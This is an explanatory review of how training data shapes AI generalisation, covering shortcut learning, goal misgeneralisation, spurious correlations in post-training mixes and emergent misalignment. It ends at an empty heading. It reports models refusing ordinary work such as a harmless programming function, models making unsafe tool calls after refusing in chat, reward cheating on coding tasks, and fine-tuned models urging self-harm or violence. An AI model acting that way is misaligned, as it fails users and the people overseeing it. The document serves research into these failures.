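# How the choice of training data shapes what AI models generalise

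## How training data selects one rule among many that fit it

An AI model learns its behaviour from examples, and any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose a chatbot's training conversations include many refusals of harmful requests, and every harmful request in them is a direct question. The chatbot may have learned to refuse all harmful requests, or only those phrased as direct questions, since both rules fit the conversations equally well. The two rules lead to different behaviour on inputs unlike the training examples, and how a model responds to such inputs is called its generalisation.

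Data curation means choosing what a model learns from, by removing, adding, relabelling or rewriting examples, or by changing their proportions. Because the data helps determine which rule a model learns, curation can change the model's behaviour in situations that no example covers, sometimes in ways the developers did not foresee. Most of the direct evidence comes from work on language models in 2025 and 2026, but earlier researchers found the same problem in image classifiers and game-playing programs.

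### Training stages and the work of curation

Developers train large language models in stages, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ones. During pretraining, the model learns to predict general text, much of it from the internet, and becomes a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Many developers now add midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses a smaller, chosen set of documents. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but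 the data typically mix general text with code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions.

The open model family Olmo 3 gives an idea of how much data each stage of training uses, since its developers at the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), midtraining on 100 billion, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents. Post-training then consisted of SFT, preference training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining total. The examples of how an assistant should behave are thus a small addition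 to a much larger body of text that people mostly wrote for other purposes.

Developers curate data differently at each stage of training. For pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicate documents, set how much text each source contributed, and repeated higher-quality documents. Other developers also filter out harmful or private material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers control both the prompt and the response in every example. They have less control in reinforcement learning, where they choose the tasks and rewards but the model produces the text it learns from.

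### Underspecification

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the training examples. Two rules that give the same outputs on every example have the same loss, so the training objective does not favour either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are kept back for testing. A pipeline that selects models only by that score returns an arbitrary one of them. Testing on held-out data cannot expose the problem, because those data also fail to distinguish between the rules.

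In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape solves this task, but so does one based on location, or one that counts white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other corners, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing because it had learned the location rule.

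Even chance can affect which rule a model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the early language model BERT on the same dataset to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs with subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

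D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where an unwanted rule fits the training data better than the intended one. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, which might include information missing from the rest of the image, so a rule had to use them to fit the training data as well as possible. More data of the same kind would only have reinforced the network's reliance on the ink. Underspecification is in one way easier to fix, because the competing rules fit the training data equally well, and adding a few examples on which their predictions differ can make the intended rule fit best.

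### Prior odds and evidence

Where the examples leave a tie, the outcome depends on the prior: what a model tends to do where its later training data offer no guidance, as set by its design and its earlier training. Probability theory has a compact formula for how a prior and new evidence combine:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one rule divided by the probability of another, before the new data arrive. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under the first rule divided by their probability under the second. If the examples are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply.

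Suppose rule A is "refuse to deceive" and rule B is "refuse to deceive in chat, comply when using tools", where a tool is any outside program the model can operate, such as an email account. Let the prior odds of A to B be 1:100. A developer now adds ten thousand chat conversations in which the assistant refuses to deceive someone. Each of them is exactly as probable under A as under B, so each has a ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 1:100. Next the developer adds a single example in which the assistant has tools and refuses. Say that this has a probability of 0.95 under A and 0.05 under B. The ratio is 19, and the odds rise to 19:100. A second such example multiplies them by 19 again:

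1/100 × 1¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ × 19² ≈ 3.6

Rule A is now more likely than the other rule, at odds of about 3.6:1. Two examples put it ahead where ten thousand could not, because only those two were cases where the rules disagree.

In practice, developers use gradient training, which adjusts millions or billions of weights in small steps. It keeps no list of candidate rules and does not perform this calculation. Real cases also need many more than two examples. Near-copies of one example add little, and there are always more than two possible rules. For example, the rule "refuse when using email, comply with every other tool" would fit any number of refusals that involve email. The formula is best read as a guide to which examples provide evidence for one rule over another.

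Something much like rule B occurs in working models. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave them to five open models, both as plain chat and with tools such as wire transfers or patient records available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 per cent (Command R 7B) and 52 per cent (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool setting. Command R's rate was low because it called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests. Each time it did, the call was unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira had earlier found in *Mind the GAP* (2026) that a model may refuse a request in words and carry out the forbidden action in the same interaction. Gupta and colleagues observe that developers train and test refusals overwhelmingly on text, which fits the odds account, but they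 did not vary the training data, so the cause remains an inference.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small experiment that varied the training data. The researchers fine-tuned several open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, then checked whether the models still called a search tool for harmful requests. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models made fewer search calls for harmful requests and kept using the tool normally for harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer calls for harmful requests, but its calls for harmless requests dropped to 80.7 per cent. Each combination was run only once, so chance may explain some of the variation, but we would expect this pattern if the models had different priors before training on the same examples.

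### What a gap in the data leaves to the prior

A model must produce some output for every input, including inputs unlike any in its fine-tuning data. If two rules differ only on such inputs, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. Leaving such inputs out of the data therefore amounts to choosing whatever the model would have done anyway.

Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of a network's prior leanings: architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. In the stars and moons example, a different architecture would have been enough to change the result, because a convolutional network applies the same detectors all over an image and so could not have taken the location shortcut. For a language model entering post-training, the obvious source to examine is its pretraining text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey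 and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many different characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. On that view, the prior is a population of personas, consistent characters that the model can take on, and the model can show another character's habits where post-training leaves its behaviour unspecified.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached a similar diagnosis of Claude 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. They hypothesise that a model reverts to its pretraining prior wherever safety training covers too little. They attribute Claude 4's misconduct in tests largely to such a gap, since its safety data were almost entirely chat without tools.

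Gaps of this sort are normal in post-training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble these data from separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour. Such a set shows the behaviour but rarely shows when to avoid it, so the model has to infer when the behaviour is appropriate. The open model Tülu 3 inferred this wrongly and learned to contradict users who were right.

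### Capability and tendency

Curation can change what a model knows or can do, and it can also change what the model tends to do. A model can easily know the right answer and still respond wrongly. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. It had the arithmetic right but tended to rebut. The tool experiments also show a difference between ability and tendency. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to the standing instructions, the share of refused requests that still led to unsafe calls fell from 25 to 3 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, which suggests that the model was able to hold back all along. In Qwen3-14B, the same reminders reduced the share only from 63 to 39 per cent.

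Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes, using examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. In one task, for instance, the sentences whose main verb had the "-ing" form were also the only ones that contained the word "the". Control tasks without this ambiguity showed that models with little pretraining could already represent the grammatical features, but when the examples fitted both rules, these models followed the superficial one. Only the public RoBERTa followed the grammatical rule with some regularity.

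The researchers then replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 per cent of the training sentences with ones that fitted the grammatical rule and contradicted the superficial one. In general, the more text a model was pretrained on, the fewer of these sentences it needed to switch to the grammatical rule. The experiment closely parallels the odds formula, with pretraining shifting the prior and the replacement sentences supplying the evidence. It also means that a test of what a model can do is weak evidence about what it will do. A developer who wants to change a model's tendency may find that the model has long had the capability and that the data lack examples of when to use it.

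### From shortcut learning to alignment

This idea is older than neural networks. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions, was reading the questioners' faces. Machine-learning researchers studied similar failures under several names, including dataset bias and covariate shift, until Geirhos and colleagues grouped them in 2020 as shortcut learning. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Image classifiers recognised cows by the grass around them and missed cows on beaches. A system for detecting pneumonia learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues stressed that such networks do generalise, often very far, but in unintended ways. They also warned that larger datasets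 rarely remove the shortcuts.

A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), explains part of the reason. Some misleading correlations come from careless sampling, as when a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of waterbirds, and better sampling removes them. Others exist in the world. Waterbirds are found mostly on water, so even a representative sample will mostly show them there. A developer who wants a model to rely on the bird rather than the background therefore has to deliberately collect extra pictures of waterbirds on land.

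In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. They argue that data shape a model's internal structure, which in turn determines how it generalises. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback both work by altering the effective training data, so they are indirect ways of programming a model. Two models with equal test scores may compute their answers differently, so testing alone cannot establish what either will do in a new setting.

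They add a more worrying possibility. Even when the data single out the right behaviour as the best fit, training may settle on a simpler rule that fits slightly worse. Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. With n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

log odds of the simple rule over the complex one ≈ Δλ · log n − Δℓ · n

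Here Δℓ is the extra loss per example from the simple rule, and Δλ is the extra complexity of the better-fitting one. The complexity penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, so the simple rule's total extra loss always outweighs it eventually, but this may take many examples. In an invented case where Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.01, the simple rule is favoured until about 9,100 examples.

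The theorem concerns Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient training need not find the most probable solution. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on small models in support of the theorem. Training in that experiment first approached a simpler solution that generalised, and only later settled on a more complex one that had memorised the training examples. A bias towards simplicity can evidently help as well as harm, and the experiment does not establish that it harms alignment in large models.

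The paper also considers the objection that a theory may be unnecessary because trial and error has worked well enough so far. It replies that engineers built steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics once pressures rose and boilers began to kill people. This analogy proves little about neural networks. The reply is stronger when put in terms of underspecification. Trial and error can compare two datasets on any situation that somebody thinks to test, but it can't distinguish between two rules that differ only in situations nobody has thought of.

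## Accidental correlations in the training mix and how to balance them

The way people gather training data can make a feature of the examples correlate with a behaviour. If the developers did not mean to teach that link, it is a spurious correlation. It is hard to know which correlations a model has learned from real data, so researchers have studied the problem by deliberately building a spurious correlation into a dataset and counting the examples that contradict it.

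### Waterbirds and CoinRun

To make the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forest or water. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, about 95 per cent of the birds of each kind had the matching background. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the group sizes, but with "land" and "water" interchanged. Sagawa and colleagues' own count of 56 waterbirds on land shows which label belongs where:

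| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network until it classified every training image correctly. It was 97.3 per cent accurate on new images when the groups were weighted as in training, but only 60 per cent accurate on its worst group, not far above guessing.

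The network also fitted the 240 training images that contradicted the background rule, which it could do by memorising them. Idrissi and colleagues demonstrate this on a small artificial dataset, where a classifier used the misleading feature for most examples and recognised the exceptions by their random noise. The equivalent rule for Waterbirds is to go by the background except in those 240 images, which fits the training data perfectly but misclassifies a new picture of a duck in a forest.

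CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them for something other than the rewarded goal.

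The agent often collected the coin, though probably by accident in most cases. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent had learned to go to the wall at the end of the level or just to move right, since both rules fitted every training level. They made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there.

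When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But such a small share is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games in which a mouse could follow either the intended goal or a stand-in for it, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually lay. In two of the games, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of levels to separate the two goals, and in the third it needed 1 per cent.

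They also prove that rare counterexamples can fail even without memorisation. Suppose that the score on each level lies between 0 and 1, and that the two goals require different behaviour in a share α of the levels. An agent that follows the wrong goal loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Suppose also that training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, the resulting agent may have the wrong goal.

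### Balanced and worst-group training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Two alternatives give small groups more influence. Let there be n examples in m groups, with n_g examples in group g and an average loss of L_g within it. Then the quantities to minimise are:

ordinary: Σ (n_g / n) · L_g

balanced: (1/m) · Σ L_g

worst-group: the largest L_g

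In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land account for 1.2 per cent of the ordinary objective and 25 per cent of the balanced one, where each of these images weighs about 62 times as much as a picture of a landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm for worst-group training changes the weights during training, raising them for groups whose loss is currently high and lowering them for the others.

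Neither method requires the developer to know how common each group will be in use. Balanced training optimises for the case where all groups are equally common. Worst-group training limits the loss on every mixture of the groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and so cannot exceed the largest of them. But both methods need a group label for every training example, so someone must already suspect that the model could rely on the background.

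After searching over training settings, Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 63.7 per cent with ordinary training, 88.0 with balanced weights and 91.4 with worst-group training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0 per cent with ordinary training to 95.1 with balanced weights and 93.5 with worst-group training. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. Balancing slightly lowered worst-group accuracy there, from 66.4 to 64.8 per cent, apparently because it overemphasised one rare group at the expense of others. With worst-group training it was 77.7 per cent.

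Both methods can fail when a large network memorises its training data. Once the network fits every training example, the loss in each group is close to zero, so the maximum loss and any weighted average are too. In a task on photographs of celebrities, worst-group training with default settings reached 41.1 per cent accuracy in the worst group, no better than ordinary training. It worked only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by stopping early.

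Another option is to discard examples from the large groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that this worked in very large models where giving the small groups extra weight failed. Idrissi and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which for Waterbirds leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1 per cent, about the same as the 87.1 per cent from worst-group training on all the images. Over four datasets, it averaged 78.8 per cent with the smaller groups and 80.5 per cent with worst-group training, with most of the difference due to MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that "just collect more data" is doubtful advice for improving accuracy on rare groups.

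Group labels mattered most when choosing which trained model to keep. Without them in the validation data, which developers use to compare models, every method Idrissi and colleagues tried lost between 10 and 24 points of worst-group accuracy. The labels can be rough, however. In the celebrity task, where hair colour was correlated with gender, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant traits. Worst-group training still reached 78.9 per cent worst-group accuracy, compared with 86.7 for exact labels and 37.8 for ordinary training. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) avoids group labels altogether by clustering maps of the pixels a trained model relied on and treating the clusters as groups.

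For game-playing agents, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a counterpart to worst-group training that also needs no labels. It selects levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on exactly the levels where the two goals require different behaviour, so it trains more on them. In one game, every version of this method produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1 per cent of levels distinguished the goals, a share at which ordinary training failed. However, the best possible score is sometimes hard to estimate, and in the most complex game poor estimates made one version worse than ordinary training. The method also cannot select a kind of level that never occurs, just as reweighting cannot help a group with no examples. In both cases, the developer has to add some.

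### How a post-training mix becomes "chunky"

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, trace accidental correlations in language models' post-training data to curation. Whoever assembles a dataset for a task also unintentionally fixes other properties that all its examples share. They fine-tuned a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, and its answers on unrelated political topics also moved to the right.

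A full post-training mix combines many datasets of this kind. The SFT data for Tülu 3 contain about 940,000 examples. One of the datasets, coconot, has roughly 11,000 prompts that teach the model to reject false premises and disagree with users. Others teach programming or mathematics, and a tiny one teaches the model who made it. Each has its own phrasing and formatting, so the style of a prompt often indicates which dataset it came from, and hence what kind of response follows. A model can therefore fit the mix by learning to choose its behaviour from the style of the prompt. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training, after the separate chunks of data.

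They built a tool, SURF, to find the resulting mistakes without access to a model's weights or training data. The user describes a behaviour and when it is inappropriate, such as contradicting someone who is right. SURF also has a list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian", which a language model extracted from the Tülu 3 prompts. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts that combine up to five attributes each. The model under test answers them, and a third model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF keeps the worst failures found so far. It weights each attribute by the total score of the kept prompts that contain it, and uses highly weighted attributes more often in the next round. The scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds.

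Murray and colleagues ran SURF on several leading models of late 2025 and examined 75 of the resulting prompts for each model and behaviour. In the search for unwarranted refusals, all 75 prompts produced failures in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, but only 1 per cent did in Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused to write an ordinary programming function whose name mentioned vouchers. The search for misplaced mathematical reasoning found no failures in any of the Claude models. SURF is designed to find failures, so these figures do not measure how often users would encounter them.

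When the researchers reworded the top prompts from each search 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, failure rates were generally still in the tens of per cent. Some failures, however, depended on tiny details. Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but never did so when the question began with "Isn't" or had brackets around the sum.

### Tracing a misplaced behaviour to its examples

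SURF can find a failure but not its cause, for which the researchers needed a model with public training data. They chose Tülu 3 and wrote a second tool, TURF. Beforehand, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, and TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning. Given a prompt and a faulty response, it then takes four steps:

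1. A language model describes the response without knowing what is wrong with it, and another picks out the descriptions most responsible for the fault.
2. TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response descriptions from the training data.
3. It counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions occurs among the prompts that led to those responses.
4. It compares the counts for the features of the faulty prompt, and names the feature with the highest count as the suspected trigger.

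In one case, a user asked a model to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model replied at length with code. TURF matched the response to training examples that contained code. The cluster for prompts that mention a programming concept scored 847 out of 1,000, compared with 312 for prompts that mention Python and 3 for prompts in Korean. These scores are not adjusted for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a very common feature could score highly without being the cause. TURF also matches examples by similarity of meaning and, unlike influence functions, does not estimate how much each training example changed the model, so its results are best treated as possible causes that still need checking.

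Several of these leads pointed to oddities in the data. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to prompts that were unrelated to programming but used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85 per cent of those uses are in a single programming dataset. Tülu 3 also sometimes claimed that other companies' models came from its own developer, the Allen Institute for AI. Only 220 of the 940,000 training examples deal with the model's identity, but these were enough to teach it a general answer to questions about who made an AI model.

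Another correlation, between LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) in prompts and a Python algebra package in responses, made Tülu 3 worse at mathematics. It comes from a mathematics dataset that supplies 6.8 per cent of the mix. In that dataset, 23 per cent of prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics sets, and 65 per cent of responses use the package. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these responses it has to invent the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to test problems without changing their meaning, use of the package rose by 50 per cent, and accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong.

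In a similar test, they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, where the expected answer is often a bare "yes" or "no". Tülu 3's answers became 70 per cent shorter on average, and its accuracy dropped by 14 per cent. Another model, Qwen2-7B, was barely affected, which suggests that Tülu 3's training caused these changes, not the difficulty of the new format. Formatting can therefore change a benchmark score even when the model can solve the problems.

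### Removing the examples or adding their opposites

About 250 of the coconot examples ask about inventions that never happened, such as James Watt's invention of the airplane, and the responses deny the premise. Tülu 3 went on to deny true premises too, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. These examples make up less than 0.03 per cent of the training mix.

Murray and colleagues tested whether these examples were the cause by training models with different numbers of them and different numbers of added examples that answer questions about true inventions. Removing false cases or adding true ones made the models deny true inventions less often. Every version still rejected more than 90 per cent of false inventions, so the models kept the behaviour that the examples were meant to teach.

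Removing false cases weakens the support for both "deny any invention" and "deny false inventions", so what the model learns depends more on its prior. Each true case added is evidence for the second rule over the first.

The researchers also varied the number of false cases with and without the rest of coconot. Without it, the models denied true inventions less often overall. Thousands of other examples of disagreement had evidently made the model more willing to contradict people, and the invention questions gave it a specific cue to do so. A developer who inspected only those 250 examples would therefore have found only part of the cause, and the same could be true of any dataset checked separately from the rest of the mix.

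A second ablation concerned Tülu 3's harmless habit of ending its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that follows 93 per cent of such problems in the training data. When the researchers removed the phrase entirely, the model never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. At intermediate levels, the model used the phrase more often when a larger proportion of examples contained it.

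### Later training, scale and context

Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove these habits. Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3 after SFT, after preference training and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some habits grew stronger and others weaker, in ways the researchers could not predict, but they generally did not disappear. The model still invented Python output even after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The habits also appeared in all three sizes of Tülu 3 (8, 70 and 405 billion weights), most consistently in the smallest. All three were trained on the same SFT data.

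Text placed before the question had a larger effect. Tülu 3 denied a true invention less often when other exchanges came before the question, even if those exchanges were themselves examples of denial. The cue it had learned probably included the absence of earlier exchanges. Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions for its Claude models, also greatly reduced the failures that SURF found in those models.

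Murray and colleagues searched for failures only in single exchanges, which makes it harder to say what the results mean for ordinary use. Long conversations may suppress some of these failures and could produce others that they did not look for. TURF traces behaviour only to the SFT data, so it would miss a cause in the preference data or in the rewards. The ablations also did not repeat the full reinforcement learning, so an effect measured after SFT may be a different size in the finished model.

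### Correcting a correlation that nobody has named

Adding true inventions requires knowing that inventions are the problem. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method, GRASP, that looks for the unwanted feature in the changes to the model's weights. They first fine-tune the model as usual and find the main direction in which each adapted weight matrix changed. They then discard that model and train again from the start, removing the part of each update that lies along this direction:

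new update = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ · uvᵀ

Here g is the original update, uvᵀ is the direction to block, and the angle brackets measure how much of g lies along it. The method assumes that an incidental feature shared by all the examples pushes the weights the same way every time, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. The largest common change should then come from the incidental feature. GRASP stops fine-tuning from adding to the weights along that direction, but keeps whatever the original model had already learned there.

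In the financial-advice experiment, GRASP reduced the political drift by more than half and also improved the advice. It had similar success with emergent misalignment, in which narrow examples of bad behaviour lead to broad misbehaviour. But if the task itself is narrow, the largest change may be what the developers want to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction before blocking it, so a person still has to judge which correlations are spurious.

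## How narrow examples of bad behaviour become general misbehaviour

Most of Tülu 3's misplaced habits resembled the examples behind them. For instance, a model that learned to deny false inventions also denied true ones. In emergent misalignment, however, the examples and the resulting behaviour seem unrelated. A model fine-tuned on computer code with security holes may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Knowing the subject of a bad example therefore does little to help a developer predict where its effects will appear.

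### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with a response that contained a vulnerability. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the responses did not warn them about it. After fine-tuning on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity.

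Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each question got a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 questions, such as how to make money quickly. A copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

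Every set of wrong answers led to broad misalignment, and none of the sets of correct answers did. Broad misalignment therefore depends on what the answers contain, and fine-tuning on a narrow subject is not enough to cause it. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because the obviously wrong answers led to more absurd or satirical responses, which the researchers counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

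After training on the bad examples, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect does not depend on undoing safety training. Reinforcement learning can also cause it. The reasoning model o3-mini became broadly misaligned when Wang and colleagues rewarded it for its own wrong answers, as did Anthropic's models after they learned to cheat on coding tasks for reward.

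### Insecure code for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe and test again in *Conditional misalignment*. One paired the original requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned.

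In the class version, the model learns to write the same vulnerable code as in the original experiment, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues proposed that the difference lies in the intent that the examples imply. A malicious assistant is far more likely than a helpful one to insert a vulnerability unasked, so an unrequested vulnerability is evidence of malice. But a helpful assistant is about as likely as a malicious one to write a vulnerability that a teacher has requested, so complying with that request is not evidence of malice.

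Dubiński and colleagues found that the examples still did some harm despite their legitimate purpose. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the class version and got almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they put the same questions inside text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. One answer to a question about gender roles said that women belong in the kitchen. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers even with the added text, so the text alone did not cause the misalignment.

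Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning that a model misbehaves only when the prompt resembles its training examples. Learning only to write flawed code on request would not explain a misaligned answer to a question about gender roles. The intent account thus explains why the class version had no effect on ordinary questions, but not why some misbehaviour remained. The remaining misbehaviour may also depend on the model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.3 per cent of the wrapped questions.

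### How many bad examples, and of what kind

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 answers to test how much the share of bad examples matters. Mild misalignment appeared when 75 per cent of the code answers were insecure, whereas 25 per cent was enough when the bad answers were subtly wrong health advice.

Dubiński and colleagues diluted the insecure code with harmless chat instead of secure code. Even with 90 per cent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions. When they added a system prompt asking for answers as a Python string, similar to the format of the coding examples, the rate rose to 25.0 per cent for that mix and was 22.3 per cent for a mix with only 20 per cent insecure code. Some misalignment appeared even when insecure code made up only 5 per cent of the mix.

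Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of harmless data used. In a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat, the rule "misbehave when the prompt looks like a coding task" fits better than "misbehave everywhere", because the chat examples contradict only the second rule. If the harmless data is instead secure answers to the same kind of coding request, the prompts offer no such cue. So if a model rarely misbehaves on ordinary questions, the harmless data may have confined the misbehaviour to certain contexts rather than removed it.

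Overall, GPT-4o misbehaved more under the coding prompt as the share of insecure code rose, but on some individual questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six copies at several of the shares, and the difference was too large to be explained by chance.

Training a few weights is enough to produce the effect. Edward Turner and colleagues produced it by training only a tiny adapter, a set of added weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. They also found it in models with as few as half a billion weights. Some of their models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of their answers were coherent.

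Researchers know less about how variety affects the outcome. Wang and colleagues deliberately generated varied questions in every area, but they mainly compared one area with another, so their results do not isolate the effect of variety. The evidence on format is better. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as program functions and insecure code as replies to requests for advice, keeping the content the same. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. It fell after both changes, so the result cannot be explained simply by bad advice spreading further than bad code.

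### How few good examples reverse it

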